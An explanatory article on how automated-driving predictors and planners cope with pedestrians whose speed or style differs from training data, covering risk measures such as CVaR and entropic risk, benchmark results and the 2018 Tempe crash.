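# How prediction-and-planning systems for automated driving cope when pedestrians behave differently from the training data

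## Forecasts, plans and pedestrians who change

To pass pedestrians safely, an automated vehicle needs to estimate where each one will be in a few seconds. Many systems split this task between two pieces of software. The *predictor*, usually a neural network trained on recorded traffic, uses a pedestrian's observed motion to produce a probability distribution over their future path. The *planner* uses these forecasts to choose the vehicle's path.

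Prediction-and-planning systems depend on pedestrians moving much as they did in the training data. If pedestrians walk more slowly or step out more boldly, the forecasts are wrong. Because the planner relies almost entirely on those forecasts, it can then choose a dangerous path even though every internal score looks fine. Most proposed remedies make the system more cautious, which tends to delay the vehicle.

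### One decision, step by step

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five modules in the usual design: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The first two find objects and lanes in the sensor data, and the last turns the chosen path into steering and braking. What happens in between, for a single pedestrian, runs roughly like this:

1. The perception software supplies the pedestrian's positions over the last few seconds, along with the map and the positions of other road users.
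2. The predictor draws K *forecast samples*. Each sample is one possible path for the pedestrian over the next several seconds.
3. The planner generates a set of candidate paths for the vehicle.
4. For every pairing of a candidate with a forecast sample, the planner computes a *cost*, a number that scores how dangerous the candidate is if the pedestrian follows that sample. It then boils the K costs down to one score per candidate and usually adds a penalty for lost progress.
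5. The vehicle starts along the candidate with the lowest score, and the cycle begins again with fresh observations, several times a second.

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes step 2 as a function that takes observations from the last few seconds and returns a probability distribution over what happens in the next few. The output is a distribution because the same observations can fit more than one future. Someone at the kerb may wait or cross, and averaging those two futures would place the person halfway into the lane, which matches neither.

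Planners differ widely in how much computation they do. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) starts from PDM, a light, rule-based planner, and follows its method to build fifteen candidates from five target speeds and three sideways offsets. PDM's predictor assumes that everyone else continues at constant velocity. *RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022), a Toyota Research Institute project on risk-aware prediction, uses a heavier planner. It samples 100 candidate paths, averages the 30 with the lowest scores, and samples again around that average, for ten rounds in total. Each decision therefore involves 1,000 candidates, and the planner computes a score for each candidate under each of K forecast samples. That means 64,000 scores when K is 64, compared with 1,000 when K is 1. Because the work grows in proportion to K, the choice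 of K matters a lot on a vehicle whose computer also has other tasks to run.

### Why developers keep the two apart

In *RAP*, Nishimura and colleagues argue that a split system is easier to maintain, debug and interpret. Kapse adds that teams can develop the modules independently and trace a malfunction to its source. Flexibility is another argument for a split system. In *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting*, Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020) steered a robot through simulated crowds of more than 50 people and pointed out that an operator could make it more or less cautious at run time by changing one parameter. A single network that maps observations directly to actions would need retraining.

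When prediction and planning are separate modules, errors in one pass to the next, so a planner that works correctly will still act on a bad forecast. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the interfaces between modules brittle, partly because a predictor can produce forecasts that the planner cannot use effectively. A planner that treats the forecasts as fixed also has trouble allowing for the car's influence on other people, who may hurry or hang back in response.

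Better forecasts also do not always lead to better driving. Distelzweig and colleagues gave several planners the true future motion of everyone nearby, and the planners drove no better. In one scene with a pedestrian on a crossing, a planner collided when it had the perfect forecast but avoided the pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate one. These planners combine prediction and planning more tightly than the plain sequence above, so the result does not apply directly to that sequence. It is still a good reason to distrust forecast accuracy as a measure of safety and to prefer *closed-loop tests*, in which the vehicle acts on its own plans and has to deal with the results.

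Fewer vehicles now keep prediction and planning strictly separate. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that take in raw sensor data and output steering commands. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has combined some of these functions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model whose decoder both predicts other road users and generates the vehicle's trajectories. But the model also keeps explicit representations of objects, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects the single black box and describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory. The terms "predictor" and "planner" fit such a system only loosely. End-to-end networks also encounter pedestrians who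 behave differently from the training data, but they produce no separate forecast that an engineer could inspect or correct.

### What can change

A *test-time shift* is a difference between the behaviour a system meets in use and the behaviour in its training data. Behaviour that matches the training data is *in-distribution*. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) make this shift measurable. They describe every recorded scene by some property, such as how safety-critical it is for the vehicle, hold back the scenes at one extreme (the top 15% for safety-criticality), and train only on the rest. Comparing scores on the unseen scenes with scores on the seen ones shows how much the shift harms performance. Some shift is unavoidable in practice because, as Wang and colleagues put it, any dataset is "only a narrow snapshot" of real behaviour.

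*Forecasting the Past*, a 2026 paper on detecting shifts, tests changes of environment (city, weather, time of day) separately from changes in how road users move. Finer distinctions are useful for pedestrians.

**Walking speed** is the simplest shift to state and to simulate, since it is one number.

**Style** covers how people yield to the vehicle, cut across its path or react to it. Kothari, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Style Transfer*, use the word more broadly, for all the social norms that govern a person's movement: preferred speed, the distance people keep from each other, and the ground they treat as walkable. These norms vary with the surroundings. For example, pedestrians keep different distances in a park than in a train station. Speed has its own heading here because a person's track often shows it but may not show their readiness to yield.

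**Grouping** changes both how fast pedestrians walk and how they decide to cross. In *Crossing Behaviour of Social Groups*, Gorrini, Crociani and colleagues (2017) filmed pairs and single pedestrians at a junction without signals and found that pairs walked more slowly while approaching, judging the traffic and crossing. One member of the pair decided to go and the companion followed. *Investigating the Role of Pedestrian Groups in Shared Spaces through Simulation Modeling* (2022) reports that average speed falls linearly as groups grow, and that groups of more than three often split. The evidence on risk-taking conflicts. The survey *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) reports that people crossing in groups pay less attention and often accept shorter gaps in traffic, but Gorrini and colleagues found no difference in accepted gap between pairs and singles. Perhaps pairs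 are too small to show the effect. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) found that people who met an automated vehicle tended to cross alongside whoever stood next to them. A predictor that forecasts each person separately will fail to anticipate someone who steps out because a neighbour did.

A change of **place** combines the other kinds of change. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) compared 24 datasets in 552 pairings, training on one dataset and testing on another. Models often failed to transfer, which they attribute to differences in layout, behaviour and sensing. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) took planners trained on North American and Singaporean traffic and tested them in four German cities and San Francisco, in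 scenes with far more pedestrians and cyclists. Such tests are realistic, but when performance drops, it is hard to say which of the many changes caused it.

### What a pedestrian's track gives away

Some of these shifts are visible before they cause harm. If a woman has crossed the pavement at 1.1 m/s for the last three seconds, a predictor can use the speed recorded in her track. But a network trained on brisk walkers may still forecast that she will speed up once she reaches the road.

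Other shifts can't be detected until late. Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, note that a past track may carry too little information about style when no interaction has yet taken place. Two people can approach a kerb identically, then one stops and the other carries on only when the car is close and the planner has the least room to respond. Similarly, a person standing still gives no evidence of their walking speed, and someone who will slow down mid-crossing to look at a phone looks like everybody else until then.

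The same authors distinguish changes of style from changes in *spurious features*, such as crowd density, which correlated with certain movements in the training data but didn't cause them. A model that has learned to associate density with how people's paths curve can make drastic errors when it meets a crowd of a different density. A model that has learned the wrong style should still produce physically plausible paths, though these can still be wrong enough to matter.

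### A crossing in numbers

A car will reach a crossing point in 3 seconds. The strip of road it will sweep runs from 2.2 m to 4.2 m along a pedestrian's line of walking. This example treats the pedestrian as a point and the car's passage as instantaneous.

At 1.5 m/s, the pedestrian has walked 4.5 m when the car arrives and is 0.3 m clear of its path. At 1.125 m/s, which is 25% slower, the pedestrian has walked about 3.4 m and is in the car's path. If the training data held only people who walk at about 1.5 m/s, nearly every forecast sample ends near the 4.5 m mark, so keeping speed appears to carry little risk and the planner has no reason to brake. In *RAP*, Nishimura and colleagues slowed a simulated pedestrian by the same 25%.

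Walking faster than expected can also be dangerous. If the pedestrian starts 3 m further back and nothing else changes, walking at 1.5 m/s brings them only to the 1.5 m mark by the time the car arrives. That is 0.7 m short of the strip, so the car passes in front. A 25% slowdown widens this gap, but a 25% increase, to 1.875 m/s, brings the pedestrian to about 2.6 m, in the car's path.

The dangerous walking speeds therefore depend on the geometry of the scene. A pedestrian ends up in front of the car at speeds between about 0.73 and 1.4 m/s from the nearer start, and between about 1.73 and 2.4 m/s from the farther one. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s is safe in both cases, but could move into danger by slowing down in the first or speeding up in the second. A fixed correction such as "assume that everyone is slower than they look" would therefore help in one case and do harm in the other. Useful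 caution has to depend on the vehicle's own path, so the cost in step 4 includes both the vehicle's path and the pedestrian's.

### Averages and tails

Step 4 did not specify how the planner turns K costs into one score. A *risk-neutral* planner takes their average. *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey by Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), contrasts this with worst-case planning, which judges a plan by its most costly outcome. A harmful event can have little effect on the average because it is unlikely. Worst-case planning can leave a robot with no acceptable plan. In the survey's example, a rescue robot finds no way through the rubble because every route carries some risk.

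*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure that roboticists borrowed from finance, sits between the two. It is the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, a share of size 1 − σ. The *risk level* σ runs from 0, where CVaR equals the ordinary average, towards 1, where it approaches the worst case. At σ = 0.95, CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes. (Some authors, Akella and colleagues among them, quote the size of the tail instead, so their 0.05 is the 0.95 used here.) For a random cost C the formula is

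$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\sigma(C)=\min_{t}\left\{\,t+\frac{1}{1-\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;C-t)\big]\right\}$$

where 𝔼 means the average over the forecasts and t is a trial threshold. Only the part of a cost above t counts, scaled up by 1/(1 − σ), and the t that gives the smallest total marks the edge of the tail.

The crossing example could have ten equally likely forecasts for the pedestrian. The pedestrian gets clear in eight, dawdles a little in one and dawdles badly in another. These numbers are invented.

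| Plan | Costs over the ten forecasts | Penalty for lost progress | Total, average cost | Total, CVaR at σ = 0.8 | Total, worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | eight 0s, one 2, one 8 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ease off | nine 0s, one 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The risk-neutral planner keeps its speed because the average cost of doing so, 1.0, is less than the 1.6 for easing off. At σ = 0.8 the tail is the worst two forecasts out of ten. For keeping speed, their costs average (2 + 8) / 2 = 5, and the planner eases off. The formula gives the same figure. With t = 2, only the cost of 8 exceeds the threshold, by 6, which averages to 0.6 over ten forecasts, and 2 + 0.6 / 0.2 = 5. A threshold of 4 gives a larger value, 6, so it is not the minimum. With these costs, the planner switches from keeping speed to easing off at σ = 0.4.

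CVaR has two weaknesses that the table doesn't show. First, it needs enough samples to represent the tail. At σ = 0.95 the tail contains only one forecast in twenty, and with a single sample CVaR equals the average. Second, it depends on the forecasts it is given. If all ten samples had shown a brisk walker, keeping speed would have scored zero on every measure in the table. CVaR may still offer some protection against new behaviour, because it equals the worst average cost over a family of distributions around the predictor's own (an *ambiguity set*), but the new behaviour may fall outside that family.

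### Four ways to respond

Developers have four main ways to handle pedestrians who behave differently from those in the training data. These methods differ in how much computation the vehicle must do while driving, whether caution learned from old behaviour covers new behaviour, and how much progress the vehicle gives up.

- **Caution in the planner** leaves the forecasts as they are and gives extra weight to the costly ones when it scores a plan, as Nishimura and colleagues did for their crowd robot in 2020.
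- **Caution in the predictor**, the approach of *RAP*, tilts the forecasts themselves towards futures that are costly for the vehicle, so that an ordinary risk-neutral planner behaves carefully without modification.
- **Correction while driving** compares recent forecasts with what people actually did and adjusts the forecasts, or the safety margin around them, on the move.
- **Training on varied behaviour** works on the driving policy, the learned rule that turns a situation into an action, by exposing it in simulation to many kinds of road user before it meets the real ones.

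## How far performance falls when pedestrians differ from the training data

The 25% slowdown that Nishimura and colleagues simulated in *RAP* is smaller than the speed differences that field studies have found between people using the same crossing on the same day.

### How much walking speeds vary

The largest differences come with age and health. In 2003, researchers for a field study published by the US National Academies recorded 3,155 street crossings and timed the people who walked. The median speed of people over 60 was about 10% slower than that of younger adults, though the sample included only 106 people over 60. The published speeds exclude the 19% of crossings in which people ran at least part way or used something like skates or a bicycle, so the full range is wider. In *Why didn’t the senior citizen cross the road?*, Western, Withall and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,110 UK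 adults over 65 with limited mobility. Only 17 reached 1.2 m/s, the walking speed typically used to time pedestrian signals. They walked four metres indoors, so their speeds on a street may differ.

People also walk more slowly in company. Gorrini and colleagues filmed pedestrians alone and in pairs, and both groups slowed down near the kerb to judge the traffic, then sped up to cross. A track that ends at the kerb is therefore a poor guide to someone's speed in the road.

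*Pedestrian Planet* (Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy, 2025) compared countries by running object-detection software on dashcam videos from YouTube. Its figures are rough. Distances were estimated from the average height of each country's population, and speeds below 0.5 m/s or above 2.5 m/s were discarded as likely errors.

The last column below applies these speeds to the earlier crossing example, with the pedestrian starting from the nearer position. The car arrives after 3 seconds and passes through the strip from 2.2 m to 4.2 m.

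| People measured | Source | Speed (m/s) | Compared with 1.45 m/s | Position when the car arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US walkers aged 13 to 60, median | National Academies | 1.45 | – | 4.4 m, clear |
| US walkers over 60, median | National Academies | 1.30 | −10% | 3.9 m, in the car's path |
| US walkers over 60, 15th percentile | National Academies | 0.92 | −37% | 2.8 m, in the car's path |
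| Single pedestrians, mean | Gorrini and colleagues | 1.35 | −7% | 4.1 m, in the car's path |
| Pairs, mean | Gorrini and colleagues | 1.13 | −22% | 3.4 m, in the car's path |
| UK over-65s with limited mobility, mean | Western and colleagues | 0.77 | −47% | 2.3 m, in the car's path |
| Worldwide mean | Alam and colleagues | 1.20 | −17% | 3.6 m, in the car's path |
| China, the fastest country | Alam and colleagues | 1.69 | +17% | 5.1 m, clear |

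In this example, a 7% difference is enough to put someone in front of the car. Pairs of pedestrians walk, on average, at almost exactly the speed that a 25% slowdown produced in the example.

Walking speeds also change over the decades, but slowly. According to MIT News' *Pedestrians now walk faster and linger less, researchers find*, people at four spots in Boston, New York and Philadelphia walked 15% faster in 2010 than in footage from around 1980, or roughly half a percent a year. The trend may not be general. When the National Academies researchers compared their results with US data from 1993, the median speed for people up to 60 had barely changed. An old dataset is probably less of a problem than one recorded among people unlike those the vehicle will encounter. Speeds can also vary within a single junction. *Vehicle and Pedestrian Traffic Signal Performance Measures Using LiDAR-Derived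 Trajectory Data* describes a junction in Utah where slow walking was more common on one crosswalk than on the others, probably because it was the shortest.

Most of this variety exists within any large city, so a big training set will contain some slow walkers. The data stops being representative where slow walkers are much more common than in the training set, as they might be outside a hospital. Style is harder to measure than speed, but waiting time is a rough indicator. Alam and colleagues found that people waited an average of 3.18 seconds worldwide before stepping out, and 6.44 seconds in Qatar. A predictor that has learned how long people usually hesitate could easily mistake a patient pedestrian for one who isn't going to cross.

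### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a second-by-second record of the software's forecasts.

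The software predicted each object's path from its recent track and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along it. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still project a crossing from their speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The software in the Uber test car that struck a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 never classified her as a pedestrian. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software then switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, discarding her tracking history each time. It predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane, and did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for another second, because Uber had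 built in a delay to guard against false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

A correct forecast would have left enough room to stop. At about 20 m/s, and within the software's braking limits, the car needed roughly 42 m. It was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact and still almost 50 m away at 2.5 seconds, when the software predicted that the "bicycle" would continue down the next lane.

NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Much of the software's failure began with wrong labels for the woman crossing the road. NTSB traced both these labels and the wrong forecasts to where she crossed, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This was a gap in the designers' assumptions rather than strictly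 in the training data, but it had the same effect on the planner, which received forecasts that ruled out a common behavior.

### Planners in unfamiliar cities

*Shift & Drift*, a benchmark by Canevaro and colleagues, measures how five planners perform when they move from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving with a simulator, to new cities without retraining. It adds 1,182 scenarios from drone recordings: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 101 in Berlin and 180 in San Francisco. In each scenario, the planner drives in place of one recorded car while everyone else repeats their recorded movements.

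PDM-Closed is the rule-based planner that builds fifteen candidate paths. PlanTF, Diffusion Planner and PLUTO learned by imitating human drivers, and PLUTO adds a layer of rules to refine its plans. CaRL learned by trial and error in simulation. Each planner gets a score out of 100 that combines collisions, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, and a serious safety violation reduces the score for that scenario to zero.

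| Planner | Score, nuPlan | Score, five new cities | Score, Munich | New cities: scenarios without an at-fault collision | New cities: progress relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 48.07 | 57.02 | 89% | 50% |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 34.00 | 29.24 | 86% | 36% |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 36.74 | 45.57 | 89% | 39% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 37.49 | 21.50 | 79% | 49% |
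| CaRL | 93.87 | 72.57 | 57.59 | 89% | 83% |
| Recorded human driver | 96.39 | 90.71 | 90.00 | 100% | 99% |

All the planners appear competent on nuPlan. In the new cities, CaRL's score falls by 23%, PDM-Closed's by 48% and PlanTF's by 60%. Diffusion Planner's score falls by 76% in Munich, where the scenarios include many complex interactions with pedestrians.

Much of the performance loss comes from cars that hardly move. PlanTF made less than a fifth of the human driver's progress in nearly half of the scenarios, and PDM-Closed did so in a third. CaRL and PDM-Closed caused collisions equally often, so much of CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed comes from making more progress.

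Canevaro and colleagues conclude that the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, fails conservatively and that imitation planners are more prone to dangerous failures. Diffusion Planner fits that description, with an at-fault collision in about a fifth of the scenarios. PlanTF and PLUTO fit it less well, because they collided only slightly more often than PDM-Closed and made even less progress. The pattern also doesn't hold in every scene. In one right turn through a crowd, Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed kept going and collided, PLUTO and CaRL gave way, and PlanTF never moved decisively. All five planners failed in the most crowded scenes.

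The test does not show how much of these falls is due to unfamiliar pedestrians, because street layout, crowding and local norms all changed together. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating these factors to future work, but their results suggest that pedestrians are only one cause. Sindelfingen was the worst city for PDM-Closed and PLUTO but the best for Diffusion Planner, which would be surprising if all the falls had the same cause. Making the other cars respond to the planner, the only change in a second version of the test, raised PLUTO's score from 36.74 to 63.03. Imitation planners can also perform badly without new pedestrians. When Canevaro and colleagues disturbed the steering and acceleration of the planner's own car in the familiar nuPlan scenes, the harshest noise cut PlanTF's score from 84.27 to 42.69, while CaRL stayed at 87.08.

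The scoring is also more lenient in the new cities. A planner can come within 0.5 seconds of a collision before it loses points, compared with 1 second in nuPlan, and can stray 3 m off the road instead of 0.3 m. Canevaro and colleagues loosened these limits because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the original ones, losing points mostly for safe manoeuvres. The change makes the two sets of scores harder to compare, but it can't explain why the scores fell, because looser limits favour the planners.

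### Predictors on held-back scenes

*ControlledShifts* measures a smaller part of the system more cleanly. Navarro and colleagues applied their method of holding back unusual scenes to about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's open dataset, which they divided in three ways. On each division, they trained four modern predictors from scratch and a simple baseline that ignores the map and all other road users. They repeated everything with a random division as a control.

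They scored the forecasts in several ways, two of which matter most here. *Final-position error* is the distance between the end point of the best of six forecasts and the true end point. The *collision rate* is the share of scenes in which a forecast path passes within 0.25 m of the path another road user actually took. The table gives the average change between familiar and held-back scenes across all five models.

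| Held-back scenes | Final-position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection (control) | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Those with the most irrelevant road users, whom the researchers then delete | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Those with the greatest safety relevance for the recording vehicle | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Those with the most distinctive road networks | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The control shows that performance falls little on new scenes that resemble the training scenes. All three shifts raise the position error, but only the one that raises it least also raises the collision rate.

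Forecast error can rise while the collision rate falls. Deleting road users leaves fewer for a forecast path to run into, which probably accounts for some of the drop in collisions. The distinctive road networks were mostly long, straight roads with few crossing points, so a forecast there can badly misjudge how far a vehicle will travel and still not collide with anyone. When the researchers deleted the irrelevant road users, the predictor Wayformer's final-position error grew from 2.43 m to 2.94 m, while its collision rate fell from 6.7% to 4.2%.

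The models also rank differently on accuracy and safety. On the control's test scenes, Wayformer's best forecast missed the final position by 2.3 m on average, compared with 10.7 m for the baseline's. But Wayformer's forecasts collided with someone in 6.1% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for the baseline's.

None of the three divisions isolates a change in pedestrian behavior, so these percentages don't estimate the effect of slower or bolder walkers. In addition, no planner uses the forecasts.

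### Why forecast error doesn't measure the system's loss

The usual scores measure the size of a forecast error but not its direction, which can determine whether the car hits the pedestrian. In the crossing example, a pedestrian who walks 25% slower than expected ends up 1.1 m short of the forecast position, in the car's path, and is hit. One who walks 25% faster ends up 1.1 m beyond it, well clear of the car.

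Another problem with scoring only the best of several forecasts is that a perfect score does not rule out a collision. Suppose that five out of six equally likely forecasts show a brisk walker and the sixth shows, correctly, a slow one. The final-position error is zero. Now suppose that a collision carries a penalty of 8, and that easing off avoids this penalty but carries one of 1.5 for lost progress. (These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier table.) For a risk-neutral planner, the expected penalty for keeping speed is 8 / 6, or about 1.3. This is less than the 1.5 for easing off, so the car keeps its speed and hits the pedestrian. A planner that uses CVaR at σ = 0.8 scores keeping speed at about 6.7, so it eases off. The two planners act differently on the same forecasts, with the same forecast error.

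A vehicle that replans several times a second can recover from a bad forecast if the pedestrian's real speed becomes obvious early enough. In Tempe, the forecasts became correct only when it was too late to stop. Position error also doesn't measure whether a car brakes for people who were never going to cross, which passengers would count as a failure. This makes it less surprising that Distelzweig and colleagues found that planners drove no better with perfect forecasts.

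Measuring the drop in performance properly requires two closed-loop tests on the same streets with the same traffic, one with pedestrians who behave like those in the training data and one with pedestrians who behave differently.

### Changing only the pedestrians

No large benchmark of complete driving systems appears to measure how far performance falls when pedestrians differ from the training data. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) comes closest. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic conditions, except for one deliberate change. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate was an average of 22.8% lower on the changed routes.

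The researchers then looked more closely at the four strongest models. These did worst in scenarios that required driving behaviour they had rarely seen, where a combined score of driving quality and success fell by 53.6%. In some of these scenarios, pedestrians walk along the road and the car has to stay behind them. Others involve roads blocked by lorries or hay bales, or a wall that usually carries a full-size picture of a road. With the wall, every model's score fell from near-perfect to zero. The 53.6% fall is therefore not an estimate of how much unfamiliar pedestrians reduce performance, because it includes failures like this one that have nothing to do with forecasting people.

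*HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) adds 4,730 human movements from motion capture and video to CARLA, including hesitant crossings and people who don't yield. Three driving systems that had few or no collisions on CARLA's standard leaderboard had up to 7.43 collisions per kilometre on HABIT. They also braked unnecessarily in up to 33% of cases. The two tests aren't matched, so the increase in collisions can't be attributed to pedestrian behaviour alone. Each of HABIT's 110 routes has its own mix of traffic and 30 pedestrians, and the weather varies.

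*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) uses a cleaner design on a small scale. In its simulations, a car approaches one zebra crossing at 30 km/h, and a model with human-like perception and individual variation replaces CARLA's scripted pedestrian. The study tests two controllers, CARLA's own planner and the open-source system Autoware. Neither learned to drive among the scripted pedestrians, so the study compares two kinds of pedestrian but does not test a change from familiar to unfamiliar behaviour.

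Better simulated pedestrians should make the missing test easier to build. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a simulated pedestrian that its developers can retrain for different traffic norms, such as cars driving more slowly and yielding more readily. They check it against ten crossing behaviours from earlier research but don't use it to compare driving planners.

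So far, researchers have isolated the effect of pedestrian behaviour only in simple simulations. Nishimura and colleagues changed just the speed of their one pedestrian, and others have sent robots through sped-up crowds. The cause of any fall in performance in these tests is clear, but the simulations leave out most of what makes a real street difficult.

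## The case for putting caution in the planner

Those who would put caution in the planner argue that the predictor should only estimate what pedestrians are likely to do, and the planner should determine how much danger to accept. Similarly, a weather service forecasts a 10% chance of rain, and a builder about to pour concrete and a commuter without an umbrella each decide what to do about it. If the service raised the figure to 60% as a precaution, neither could tell how likely rain was, and nobody could check the forecasts against the weather.

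Engineers also can't determine from recordings of pedestrians how much danger a vehicle should accept. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks a vehicle's candidate paths under several measures of risk and finds no path that is best under all of them. The ranking depends on the measure and on the level of risk that someone has judged acceptable. On this view, that judgement belongs in the planner, where engineers can see and change it.

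### Replacing the average

A cautious planner draws forecast samples and scores every candidate path on every sample, as a risk-neutral one does. But it reduces each candidate's K costs to one score by averaging only the highest 1 − σ share of them. With 20 samples and σ = 0.8, it averages the four highest. The planner then adds the penalty for lost progress as usual and chooses the candidate with the lowest total.

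The planner in *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026), designed for robots moving among obstacles, averages several bad outcomes. If it used only the worst one, a single extreme or noisy sample would dominate the score, and the robot might brake, hesitate or take a long detour even when most plausible futures were safe. The planner applies CVaR only to danger and uses the ordinary average for progress, so it doesn't penalise a path twice for being slow in a few futures.

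### Entropic risk and CVaR

CVaR is not the only alternative to the average. Control engineers have long used *entropic risk*:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\theta(C)=\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big]$$

Entropic risk takes the exponential of each cost, averages the results and converts the average back with a logarithm. Exponentials grow quickly, so high costs get extra weight, and the positive parameter θ sets how much. When θ is near zero, entropic risk is close to the average cost plus θ/2 times the variance, so it penalises plans whose costs vary a lot. As θ grows, it approaches the worst-case cost.

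In the earlier invented example, keeping speed had a cost of 0 in eight forecasts, 2 in one and 8 in another. At θ = 1, the entropic risk of keeping speed is about 5.7, compared with a total of 1.7 for easing off. The planner switches from keeping speed to easing off at a θ of about 0.16.

CVaR depends only on the outcomes in the tail, so two plans with the same worst outcomes get the same score even if their other outcomes differ. Entropic risk depends on every outcome but gives much more weight to costly ones. In the example at θ = 1, the single cost of 8 makes up more than 99% of the average inside the logarithm.

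CVaR and entropic risk also respond differently to the scale of the costs. If an engineer doubles every cost and penalty, a planner using CVaR makes the same choices, but one using entropic risk behaves as if θ had doubled. Akella and colleagues list proportional scaling as one of four conditions for a "coherent" risk measure, and CVaR meets all four. This makes σ easier to explain than θ, because a σ of 0.95 always means the worst 5% of outcomes, whereas a θ of 1 can be interpreted only by someone who knows how the engineers set the costs.

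Entropic risk is smooth, which helps planners that improve a path by following gradients. Nishimura and colleagues chose it for their 2020 work on crowds because they could compute it in real time from forecasts with several distinct outcomes, although they accepted that it gives no statistical assurance of safety. They considered the same computation very hard with CVaR. Two years later, in *RAP*, Nishimura and colleagues used CVaR.

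### A robot in a crowd

The 2020 system used forecasts from Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts the movements of several people together and represents distinct behaviours explicitly. The system drew 30 samples per person, looked 4.8 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

In each cycle, the robot compared its previous plan with 16 alternatives, each a push in one of eight directions at one of two strengths. It chose the option with the lowest entropic risk, then looked for a change in acceleration, lasting at most 0.08 seconds, that would lower the risk further. The cost function combined distance from the intended route, control effort and a penalty that rose steeply near each person.

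Nishimura and colleagues first tested the planner in simulations that replayed recordings of real pedestrians, so the pedestrians did not react to the robot. The busiest scene had 95 people, with 36 to 54 present at any moment. Even with the risk setting at zero, the planner was safer and more efficient than the other methods that ran in real time. One of those methods collided repeatedly because it assumed that pedestrians would also move to avoid the robot.

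Raising θ to 1 made the robot's minimum distance from a person more consistent. Over 100 runs in each of three scenes, the standard deviation of that distance fell by 11%, 12% and 24%. This reduction doesn't by itself show that the robot stayed farther from people. The minimum distance did increase in the busiest scene, but there the cautious robot could not get near its goal.

The risk-sensitivity setting, θ, also changed the kind of manoeuvre the robot chose. In a simpler simulation, one person walked across the robot's path, and the robot yielded more often as θ rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Making the collision penalty higher or wider increased the distance between the robot and the person but had no consistent effect on yielding. This is good evidence that risk sensitivity has an effect that ordinary tuning of the cost function does not.

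In the physical test, a robot crossed a room with five people in it, five times per setting. When the forecasts ignored the robot's plans, the robot was unsafe at θ = 0 and too conservative at θ = 1. When the forecasts accounted for how people might respond to each plan it considered, the robot had no collisions at either value of θ and performed best on average at θ = 1.

These experiments provide little evidence about test-time shift. The researchers trained the predictor without the recordings used for each test, so the location was new to it, but they did not measure how much this affected the results. In the physical test, they told the participants to walk at normal speeds.

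### Keeping more than one plan open

A single path that is safe in every plausible future can be needlessly slow, because only one of those futures will happen. *Contingency planning* avoids this by committing the vehicle to a first stretch that is acceptably safe in all of them, then preparing a separate continuation for each future that has to suit only that one.

*RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) combined this with an explicit limit on risk. Its planner multiplies the probability of a collision by its severity, which depends on the masses and speeds involved, and discards any path on which the result exceeds 5% at any moment. The limit therefore removes candidate paths, whereas CVaR and entropic risk change their scores. The planner also updates its estimates of other drivers' intentions as it observes them.

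They ran 100 simulations of a T-junction with two other vehicles whose intentions were unknown:

| Planner | Distance covered | Average closest approach | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, safe against all forecasts | 83.2 m | 2.08 m | 0% |
| Contingency planning without belief updates | 85.6 m | 1.94 m | 0% |
| RACP | 91.3 m | 1.58 m | 0% |
| One path, based on the likeliest forecast | 96.6 m | 1.06 m | 3.94% |

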